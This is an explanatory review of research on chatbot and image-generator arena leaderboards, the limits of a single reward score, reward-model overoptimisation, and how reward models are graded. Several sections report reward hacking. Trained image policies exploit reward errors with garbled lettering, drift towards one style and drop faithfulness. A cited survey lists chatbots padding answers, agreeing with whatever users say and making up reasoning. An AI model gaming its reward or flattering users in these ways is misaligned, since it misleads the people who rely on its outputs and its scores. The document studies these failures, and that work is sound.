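The same votes can come from a mildly divided population or a polarised one. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations that rank six chatbots, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, opinions are more mixed and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The head-to-head results are identical, so Bradley–Terry ranks the chatbots from a to f in both. The top three include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three chatbots that 40% of people like least.

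Haghtalab and colleagues call a list of the top k models locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. The polarised list of a, b and c fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three.

They then used Arena data on 20 chatbots to simulate voters whose tastes cluster by type of prompt. The Bradley–Terry top four and top five were both unstable when voters within each cluster were very similar, but only the top five was unstable when those voters varied moderately. Because the voters were simulated, this shows that instability is plausible on Arena but doesn't show how many real users it affects. A leaderboard could serve both groups by moving f into the top three, but a single reward can't, because it gives each output one number for everyone.

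*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) looks for real divisions among voters in about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 chatbots in 116 languages. Rankings differed sharply by language. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last in votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, so individual results like this one may be partly luck.

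Two of their other figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Opposing votes on the same pair of models cancelled out 72% of decisive votes. But if one model beats another by 64% to 36%, 72% of the votes cancel out even if the voters differ only by chance. They also found that five rankings together "cover" 96% of votes, while the single global ranking covers 21%. But a vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it well, so even a ranking paired with its exact reverse would cover many votes cast at random.

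Differences between languages are a bigger problem for a leaderboard than for a reward model, which takes the prompt as input and can learn what speakers of each language prefer. But a reward model can't account for differences between two people who type the same prompt.

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, measured how much personal taste matters, using votes from 631 people in the Pick-a-Pic app. They scored each picture on a shared set of visual dimensions and estimated how much weight each person gave each dimension. For people with 31 to 60 votes to learn from, the personal weights correctly predicted 77% of their other votes, while one set of weights for everyone predicted 69%.

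The 69% is close to PickScore's 70% on votes from the same app. Some of the apparent noise in votes under a shared reward model therefore seems to be stable personal taste. The gap may overstate this, since people often voted several times on one prompt. If those votes were split between the training and test data, the personal model had an unfair advantage.

### Near-copies are easier to tell apart

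The chain rule also fails in a consistent way for models that resemble each other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots. They added a multiplier to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (s_A − s_B).

For unrelated models, k is 1. A larger k means that votes are more lopsided than the scores predict.

| Relationship between the two models | k | 95% interval |
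|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of the decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

The likely reason is that near-copies share most of the qualities on which people's tastes differ. A voter choosing between two recordings of the same symphony will usually pick the better performance, because whether they like the symphony makes no difference. If the choice is between a symphony and a jazz album, taste in music matters a great deal and the quality of the performance decides fewer votes.

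Each option's appeal to a voter is its score plus a random part. If the random parts of two options each have variance v and their correlation is ρ, the difference between them has variance 2v(1 − ρ). When the correlation is high, this difference varies less, so votes show the gap in quality more clearly. If unrelated models have a correlation of zero, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between versions.

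The wording of the answers supports this explanation. In a newer set of about 136,000 votes, pairs of models with more similar wording had more lopsided results, and knowing which lab made them added little. In the older data, the family relationship still mattered after accounting for wording. Bakshi and colleagues can't tell whether the effect comes from how each person judges or from different voters liking different model families.

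The multipliers barely affect the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. Including the multipliers moved models by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8. They matter more to a lab that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models stayed about 2.5 percentage points off, regardless of the number of votes.

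Outputs from the same policy are often near-copies too, and Bakshi and colleagues suggest that a reward model may misjudge the gaps between them. They present this only as a hypothesis, because their Arena evidence concerns ratings of whole models. They tested it on human comparisons of summaries and got a multiplier of 1.17 for two summaries from the same policy. The multiplier fell to 1.02 when they used only the training split, and they consider the test inconclusive.

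### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to identify the better output can predict vote shares incorrectly as long as it puts outputs in the right order, a property they call order consistency. For example, doubling every reward changes the predicted vote shares but not which output has the highest reward.

The Bradley–Terry loss is then one way to learn the order. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, for each output separately, whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's score as the reward. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 experiments and concluded that the classifier is a workable and more flexible alternative.

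This argument largely resolves the worry about near-copies, because a multiplier of 1.37 widens the margin of a win without changing which output wins. The argument is strongest when a developer generates several pictures and keeps the one with the highest reward.

The size of the reward matters more when a developer trains a policy with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Shirali and colleagues give the standard result that the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original policy makes two pictures equally often, their rewards differ by 1 and β is 1, the best policy makes the higher-reward picture 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88% without changing the pictures' order. Size also matters in Arena's AutoEval, which turns differences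 in reward into fractional votes.

Order consistency also requires a correct order to preserve. In the three-picture example, A ranks first by average win rate and B ranks first by majority vote. Either could have the higher average benefit, depending on how much the 40% care about the constraint. A developer has to decide whether the reward should represent average win rate, majority vote or average benefit before checking whether the model has learned it.

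### Alternatives to a single score

The smallest change is to model ties explicitly. Davidson's version of the formula, which Bakshi and colleagues use, makes the chances of the three results proportional to

A wins: exp(gap/2), B wins: exp(−gap/2), tie: ν,

where ν sets how common ties are. With a gap of 0.8 and ν equal to 1, A wins 47% of votes, B wins 21% and 32% are ties. A still wins 69% of the decisive votes, as in the ordinary formula.

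Pairs of related chatbots tie more often than pairs of unrelated ones, so letting the tie parameter ν differ between the two kinds of pair improves the predictions. On a random sample of the older Arena votes, modelling ties accounted for almost all of the improvement from Bakshi and colleagues' full correction, which reduced the loss by only about 0.1%. Modelling ties uses information that a reward model would otherwise lose, but the model still gives each output one score for all voters.

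A reward model can also estimate how much people disagree about an output. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that return a range of possible scores instead of one number. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but did not give the models the criterion used for each choice. The models detected more unexplained disagreement in the combined data than in either part alone.

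The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. One of the new models did so 13% of the time when the researchers used the pessimistic end of its range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The same method could lower the reward for a beautiful picture that breaks a constraint some people care about, but it could also penalise an unusual style that some people love and others dislike.

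General preference models take two outputs together and predict which one people will prefer, without scoring either. This lets them represent circular preferences. Nash learning then looks for a policy whose outputs win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest possible worst-case distortion, while the usual method, which maximises a single fitted reward, can have far higher distortion.

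Nash learning has a better guarantee about average benefit, but it isn't necessarily more faithful to the prompt. In the three-picture example, it always chooses B, which breaks the constraint but beats both rivals. Nash learning also needs many more comparisons. Scoring 24 pictures for a prompt takes 24 rewards, while comparing every pair takes 276 predictions.

There is little evidence that arena leaderboards need this flexibility. When Bakshi and colleagues fitted a general preference model to whole chatbots, it predicted new votes barely better than the Bradley–Terry formula and did worse on pairs of chatbots it had not seen. Their test does not cover preferences between individual outputs, which could be more circular than preferences between chatbots.

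Personal reward models deal with disagreement most directly, since they could score A higher for people who care about the constraint and B higher for everyone else. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, argue that averaging over such differences produces inaccurate rewards and serves some groups badly. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, pictures made with a personal reward beat those from the unpersonalised generator in 63% of comparisons.

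Their method begins with weights shared by everyone and adjusts them as a person votes, so it can also serve people who have cast few votes. But it requires data that links each person's votes, and the Arena data that Moondra and colleagues used does not identify voters. Without those links, choices between two outputs may not be enough to separate the groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work in which Chidambaram and colleagues reach this conclusion and recommend collecting richer feedback. An arena could, for instance, ask people to rank three pictures, which in the three-picture example would immediately reveal the 40% who would rather have a poor picture than one that breaks the constraint.

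## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score?

Disagreement between voters limits what a single score can mean, but training a model to raise that score would create a problem even if all voters agreed. As the model learns to earn more reward, its pictures become less like the ones people voted on, so the reward model has to score kinds of pictures that no voter compared.

### Why training finds a reward model's mistakes

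Suppose one in 10,000 of a generator's pictures has meaningless lettering in the background. People dislike the lettering, but the reward model scores these pictures 5 points higher than ordinary ones. A test on a few thousand votes would include almost none of these pictures, so the mistake would hardly affect the reward model's measured accuracy.

Training greatly increases the effect of the same mistake. The best policy multiplies each picture's original probability by exp(reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If β is 0.5, the pictures with lettering become exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the rest, and their share rises from 0.01% to 69%.

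A real training run moves towards this result by trial and error. Ban and colleagues generate 1,152 pictures per step when they train FLUX.2-dev, so a one-in-10,000 picture would turn up about once every nine steps. Each one would get a high reward, and the algorithm would then make similar pictures more likely.

### How gains pay for losses

A policy can also raise its reward with ordinary-looking pictures, by giving up a quality that the reward model undervalues. Suppose the reward is

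reward = 1.0 × aesthetics + 0.2 × faithfulness.

Leaving out a requested object lowers faithfulness by 1, which lowers the reward by 0.2. If the simpler scene scores 0.5 higher on aesthetics, the reward changes by 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. Leaving out the object raises the reward whenever the aesthetic gain is above 0.2.

This is a good trade if users care that little about the object. If they give faithfulness a weight of 0.8, the same change is worth 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 to them, so the reward rises while the picture gets worse.

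The faulty reward would still do very well in a test on existing pictures. Suppose aesthetics and faithfulness are unrelated and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for aesthetics and only 0.3 for faithfulness. The reward then puts about 94% of pairs in the order that users would, because most pairs differ mainly in aesthetics, which it weights correctly. This agreement falls during training, because the policy can keep giving up faithfulness until its pictures omit far more than the ones in the test.

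A neural network's scores imply how much better light makes up for a missing earring, even though the network does not use two fixed weights. Because so few votes depend on the earring, the network can easily penalize its absence too little. Ban and colleagues explain their own preference-only results by saying that gains in qualities that are easier to improve, such as aesthetics, can make up for lost faithfulness.

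### The curve of reward against quality

To see when training starts to do harm, researchers need to measure true quality at every stage, and asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, as a normal reward model is trained on votes. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

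At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell.

Gao and colleagues used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method moved the policy's output probabilities from where they started, using a quantity called KL divergence. For best-of-n it is

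K = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 2.2 for the best of 24 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Writing d for the square root of K, they found that these formulas fit the change in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d).

Here a measures how quickly quality improves at the start, and b measures how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

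With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers improves the gold score by 0.83. The improvement peaks at 1.00 with the best of 150 and falls to 0.66 with the best of 60,000. The formula also implies that the whole gain disappears at four times the K of the peak, compared with about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow normal curves. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the two vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, quality never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise must break these assumptions or some other kind of failure must be involved. Large errors on unusual outputs, like the pictures with lettering, would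 be one such failure.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same K, so the larger policy did not overoptimise more, though it gained less from training. A penalty for drifting did not help much. It worked like stopping early, since the gold score at any given K was the same with or without it. The researchers warn that the penalty result could depend on their training settings.

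### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons delayed the fall, but they could not find a clear formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They treat every possible answer as having a quality drawn at random from a normal curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average gain is at most

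σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second term in the minimum comes from counting the answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and we know nothing about any other answer. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of ln N.

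The safe amount of optimisation grows very slowly with the number of votes. If 1,000 comparisons are relevant to a prompt (pM = 1,000), the second term is 7.6. With a million relevant comparisons, it is 14.5. A thousand times as many votes allow less than twice the divergence and raise the largest possible gain by only 38%. Optimising beyond the safe amount brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation.

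The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair, but a neural network can generalise from one answer to similar ones. So Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula on real networks. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena's chat data, generated 600 answers to each and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs. They then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fit better than formulas in which the gain grows in proportion to M or to its square root. As in the earlier work, a reward model was the standard of quality, so the results do not show how human judgements would change.

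*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a later analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that choose between finished outputs. Depending on the conditions, quality can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The result depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the outputs that optimisation selects. A reward that is 5 points too high for every picture, for instance, does no harm.

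One response is to collect new votes on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

### Training older image generators on one reward

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues trained two openly available image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, on 10,000 prompts from Arena's image site. Each basic run used one reward. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared each trained model's images with those of its base model on 1,000 new prompts, judging every pair in both orders.

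Training Stable Diffusion on HPSv3 clearly shows overoptimisation. After 1,000 steps, the HPSv3 score had risen by 33%, while checklist faithfulness had fallen by about 14%. The judge preferred the trained policy to its base only 32.9% of the time. The 33% is a poor measure of the size of the change because a Bradley–Terry reward, unlike the faithfulness score, has no natural zero.

The table shows win rates against the base model, and faithfulness on the difficult prompts of Arena-T2I Hard. The last row combines PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward-2.0, a judging model trained on several kinds of human preference data.

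| Reward used for training | Stable Diffusion 3.5: win rate | Stable Diffusion 3.5: faithfulness | FLUX.1-dev: win rate | FLUX.1-dev: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | – | 0.328 | – | 0.446 |
| PickScore | 52.2% | 0.353 | 60.8% | 0.463 |
| HPSv3 | 32.9% | 0.281 | 50.7% | 0.468 |
| Average of four rewards | 38.2% | 0.322 | 51.0% | 0.461 |

Training on a preference reward is not always harmful. The judge rated FLUX.1-dev clearly better after PickScore training, and faithfulness on hard prompts rose slightly for both generators, though FLUX.1-dev's faithfulness on the 1,000 ordinary prompts fell slightly, by 1.1%. Training on HPSv3 badly damaged Stable Diffusion but left FLUX.1-dev about level with its base model.

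A penalty for drifting does not explain the difference between the generators. The Stable Diffusion runs had one and the FLUX.1-dev runs did not.

Averaging the four rewards did not help, probably because they share some errors. Averaging four rewards with equally large errors cuts the error variance to 25% if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 85% if their correlation is 0.8. Ban and colleagues similarly conclude that averaging amplifies a bias toward aesthetics that all four rewards share.

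Whether a run looks harmful also depends on the benchmark. Kao and colleagues trained the same version of Stable Diffusion on HPSv3 and tested it on two benchmarks of how well pictures follow prompts. On short prompts, the score rose from 65.3 to 68.8 on TIIF but fell from 61.0 to 58.8 on UniGenBench++. About half of the TIIF gain came from one category, text rendering, which rose from 45.7 to 62.0. Much of the UniGenBench++ loss came from style, grammar and actions.

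Hong and colleagues trained two sizes of the generator Janus-Pro on HPS and found a difference between them on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics.

| Janus-Pro version | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, before | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1 billion parameters, after | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
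| 7 billion parameters, before | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7 billion parameters, after | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |

The small version improved on every measure, while the large one's images became prettier but less realistic and slightly less consistent. A weak generator may have so many faults that almost any sensible reward helps it, while a better one has more good qualities that training can damage. Better generators don't always lose more, though. FLUX.1-dev started with higher faithfulness than Stable Diffusion and held up better under HPSv3 training.

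### Arena's reward model on newer generators

The Arena reward model was trained on far more votes than PickScore and uses a much more capable network. Still, when Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on its score alone, the policy gained almost nothing. Its highest win rate against the base model, across five checks during training, was 50.7%. The best PickScore policy won 46.1% of comparisons, and the win rate under PickScore training was already below 50% at the first check, after about 35,000 pictures.

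Gemini 3.5 Flash judged these comparisons. GPT-5.4 then judged the same pictures and reached different verdicts on FLUX.2-dev. Both judges found large losses on Ideogram 4, which was the highest-ranked open image generator on Arena before this work.

| Base generator | Reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena's reward model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
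| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4 | Arena's reward model | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram 4 | PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

For FLUX.2-dev, the sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so chance does not explain why the judges' results differ for Arena's reward model. Neither reward produced an improvement under both judges, and Gemini's column alone does not show that Arena's reward model is the better target. The win rates are also slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same 1,000 prompts.

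The Ideogram 4 runs combined the preference reward with a reward for rendering requested text correctly. The researchers added the second reward because training tended to damage the generator's ability to write text in pictures. Even with this addition, the policies lost heavily.

Training FLUX.2-dev with either reward made its pictures less faithful to the prompt. When Gemini judged only faithfulness, both trained policies won less than half the time, and their win rates kept falling as training continued. The policy trained with Arena's reward model stayed level with the base or ahead of it on aesthetics. This matches the example with weights of 1.0 and 0.2, where a policy gives up faithfulness to gain a little beauty.

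The damage seems to be smaller on simpler prompts. On 791 public prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, the preference-only policy won 52.7% of comparisons with the base. Ban and colleagues consider these prompts generally simpler than Arena's, so a policy has fewer details to lose.

Other rewards can fail in the same way. A policy trained only on the faithfulness checklist won 36.6% against FLUX.2-dev, less than the policies trained on either preference reward, and its pictures lost detail. An existing recipe that mainly combines PickScore, HPSv2 and a measure of how well a picture matches its caption did worse still, at 29.0%. Training on any score that omits part of what people want can lead the policy to neglect that part, which is why the same researchers then combined a preference reward with checklists.

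### Would people agree with the AI judges?

AI judges produced nearly all of these win rates, and their instructions may make them stricter about prompts than arena voters are. The instructions in both papers by Ban and colleagues list faithfulness to the prompt as the first criterion and the match between text and image as a later one. A judge that follows them will notice a missing earring more often than a voter who glances at two pictures.

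For *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues also collected 1,899 human votes, all comparing a policy trained on both PickScore and a faithfulness checklist with the alternatives. People preferred this policy to the untrained base model in 55.9% of votes, to the policy trained on PickScore alone in 56.2%, and to the one trained on HPSv3 alone in 63.0%. Nobody compared a policy trained on a single reward directly with the base model.

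The Bradley–Terry chain rule gives a rough estimate of how such votes would have gone. The common opponent's odds of winning were 425 to 335 against the base and 119 to 70 against the HPSv3 policy. Dividing the first odds by the second gives the HPSv3 policy odds of about 0.75 to 1 of beating the base, or a 43% chance.

| Reward used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Win rate against base, AI judge | Estimated win rate against base, people | 95% interval for the estimate |
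|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 52.2% | 50% | 43% to 57% |
| HPSv3 | 32.9% | 43% | 35% to 51% |
| Average of four rewards | 38.2% | 35% | 28% to 42% |
| ImageReward | 32.8% | 6% | 3% to 10% |

The chain rule fits related models only approximately, so these estimates could be several points off. They support the judge's results that PickScore did little for Stable Diffusion and that averaging four rewards made it worse. HPSv3 may have reduced human preference less than the judge's results indicate. People evidently liked images from the ImageReward policy much less than the base model's. The two scored about the same for faithfulness on the hard prompts (0.331 for ImageReward against 0.328), so people must have objected to something else. Ban and colleagues suggest it was visible artifacts.

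No preference-only policy has been tested in live votes on Arena; Ban and colleagues entered only policies that were also trained using checklists. The votes on those entries can still be used to check the judges. The final FLUX.2-dev policy scored 69 points above its base on Arena, which implies a win rate of about 60%, compared with 66.0% when Gemini judged and 57.2% when GPT-5.4 did. Both judges correctly favored the final policy, but Gemini overestimated its advantage. A live test of the preference-only policies would be especially useful because their reward model was trained on votes from the same site. If voters rated the pictures much higher than the judges did, part of the apparent failure would reflect a disagreement about how much faithfulness matters.

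### What the exploits look like

Ban and colleagues describe the pictures from preference-only training with Arena's reward model as drifting towards generic decoration and sometimes missing requested content. They examined a more successful policy in greater detail. It had learned from Arena's reward model plus checklists for faithfulness and constraints, and they looked through 205 of its failures. Two kinds kept recurring:

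- **Garbled text.** A prompt asked for no writing at all, and the policy put meaningless strings of letters on a napkin.
- **Drift to photorealism.** A prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow. The base generator kept to it, but the trained policy produced something close to a photograph.

The researchers blame the preference reward for both. They do not explain why it would score them highly, but the votes suggest possible reasons. Photorealistic scenes are a common request on Arena's image site, so the reward model was probably trained on many votes in which the more photorealistic image won. Generators that produce legible text may also win often, and a reward model could learn to score lettering highly even when it spells nothing. Favouring photorealism and favouring lettering would each predict many votes correctly. The researchers saw no clear exploits on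 Ideogram 4, but its training also included the reward for getting requested text right, which may have discouraged garbled lettering.

With a different reward model, the style can drift in the opposite direction. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator moved towards anime and illustration whenever the prompt did not ask for realism. It also added people to scenes that did not call for them, much as the policy that Kao and colleagues trained on HPSv3 added a person to a picture of a hat and a snowball. In the anime case, the researchers tracked PickScore as an outside check, and it rose with the training reward at first but later stalled or fell.

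HPS gives higher scores to images with bright colours. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro policies on it, the policies first produced vivid backgrounds and then over-saturated, unrealistic pictures. With the smaller generator, several of the other measures collapsed soon after 1,200 training steps.

Their pictures also had structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. These faults appeared under every reward they tried, including one based on an object detector, which has nothing to do with human preferences. Such faults can appear even when the reward doesn't favour them. HPS scored the clean picture higher in only 53% of test pairs, so warping a racket barely lowers the score, and training doesn't discourage it if the change makes the colours better. A separate aesthetics predictor scored the defective picture higher in 58%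 of pairs.

### Tuning chatbots for arena votes

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists padding answers, agreeing with whatever the user says and making up reasoning as ways a chatbot can raise its reward. It treats them as tactics that a policy can combine.

A company can also tune a chatbot directly for votes, as Meta did with the version of Llama 4 it entered on the arena in April 2025. The entry's score accurately reflected voters' choices, but it was misleading because readers assumed it applied to the model that people could download, which was a different version.

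*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that training on more arena data roughly doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, which suggests how much such tuning can help. The experiment did not involve training a policy to maximise a reward model's score, though, so it does not show whether the gains would have continued or reversed under heavier optimisation.

Overoptimisation happens because the reward model predicts votes imperfectly. A chatbot trained on a perfect reward model would avoid this problem, but it would still learn everything that voters reward. The arena voters in the study by Movva and colleagues overwhelmingly preferred chatbots that complied with toxic requests to ones that refused. A chatbot trained on perfect predictions of those votes would learn to comply, and its win rate would rise as a result.

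## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better trained model?

Because training exploits a reward model's mistakes, developers look for reward models that make fewer of them. They usually choose by accuracy, since training a policy with every candidate would cost too much. Accuracy helps, but how much depends on how the developer uses the reward and on which outputs the accuracy test contains.

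### How researchers grade reward models

The simplest way to grade a reward model is to count how often it gives the winner the higher score on votes held out of training. PickScore's 70% was measured this way. Voters make mistakes, so other tests use pairs with a known right choice, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem.

Researchers can also test a reward model through best-of-N selection, by having it pick one of N outputs and checking how good its picks are. This takes much less compute than training because the policy's weights don't change. Developers also use best-of-N selection to improve finished systems, a practice that *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* calls inference-time scaling.

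Researchers can also check whether a reward model puts whole AI models in the same order as voters do, as Arena did for AutoEval.

A developer who wants to train a policy cares about a different result, how good the policy is after training. To measure that, researchers have to train copies of the same policy with different reward models, keep everything else fixed and compare the copies.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

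In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) were the first to link a reward model benchmark to live votes on the trained policies. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models that were popular and highly rated at the time then scored the 128,000 answers.

The researchers used the scores from each of the nine reward models to build a separate training set. For every prompt, the "chosen" answer was the one with the highest score, and the "rejected" answer was the one at a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. The researchers then trained one copy of the chatbot on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

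Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine trained chatbots with each other, with the original and with two other Llama models. The table also shows how each reward model did on three tests: 16,038 earlier arena votes, pairs of answers that a program could check, and the ranking of 20 well-known chatbots.

| Reward model | Accuracy on arena votes | Accuracy on checkable answers | Rank correlation with voters' order of 20 chatbots | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
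|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (original chatbot) | – | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 0.95 | 1173 |
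| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The best of the nine trained chatbots scored 38 points above the original, so it should win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so training probably did not make those four worse, but it did not noticeably improve them either.

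A reward model's accuracy on arena votes was the best predictor of its trained chatbot's final score, with a published correlation of about 0.71, compared with 0.60 for accuracy on checkable answers. How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots predicted almost nothing. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 chatbots best, but it was the least accurate on single votes, and its trained chatbot did no better than the original. Random errors largely cancel out in a ranking, but in training each error puts a wrong pair in the data. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose one for leaderboards.

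The correlation rose to as much as 0.80 when the researchers graded each reward model by its accuracy on its weaker prompt categories instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a chatbot can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area during training.

Nine reward models are too few to support firm conclusions. With nine points, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers also tried many combinations of metric and category, and the highest of many correlations will be partly luck. The correlation falls to about 0.28 without the two Athene models, whose developers include four of the paper's authors.

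The experiment was also a favourable test for accuracy on arena votes, because the final judgements and most of the training prompts came from the same site as the votes in the accuracy test. As the researchers acknowledge, they used only one base chatbot, and DPO trains on a fixed set of answers. A policy that generates new answers throughout training has more chances to produce answers that the reward model misjudges.

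Accuracy can mislead even when it is measured on arena votes. A rule that always picks the longer answer gets 59.8% of the votes right, which is more than three of the nine reward models do. One of those three, OffsetBias, still improved the chatbot by 22 points. On checkable answers, OffsetBias was right 64% of the time and the length rule 46%, so the two had similar accuracy on votes for very different reasons.

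### When a benchmark points the wrong way

Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the results. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, each with one better and one worse answer, in four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) lists Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 93.8 and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward at 92.0, among the best scores available in October 2024. Neither model improved the chatbot in the experiment by Frick and colleagues.

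Frick and colleagues argue that benchmark builders often create the worse answer artificially, for example by damaging a good one or changing the prompt to force an error. A reward model that detects such errors may still be poor at comparing two ordinary answers from the same chatbot.

Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for ones they had trained themselves. They see this as a possible sign of such tuning.

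The negative correlation applies only to top reward models. All nine had been chosen partly for their high RewardBench scores, and small differences among high scores can be meaningless even if a low score does indicate a problem. The correlation is therefore not evidence that a reward model with a score of 60 would work better than one with 90.

### Selecting outputs and training on them

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's performance in both of its uses. For best-of-N selection, a chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it scored highest. Their RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) had found a similar relationship for its own benchmark on code and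 maths problems.

The relationship was much weaker for training. The researchers trained the chatbot Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates new answers during training. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the chatbot to about the same level, near the 60.3 that DPO reached with similar data.

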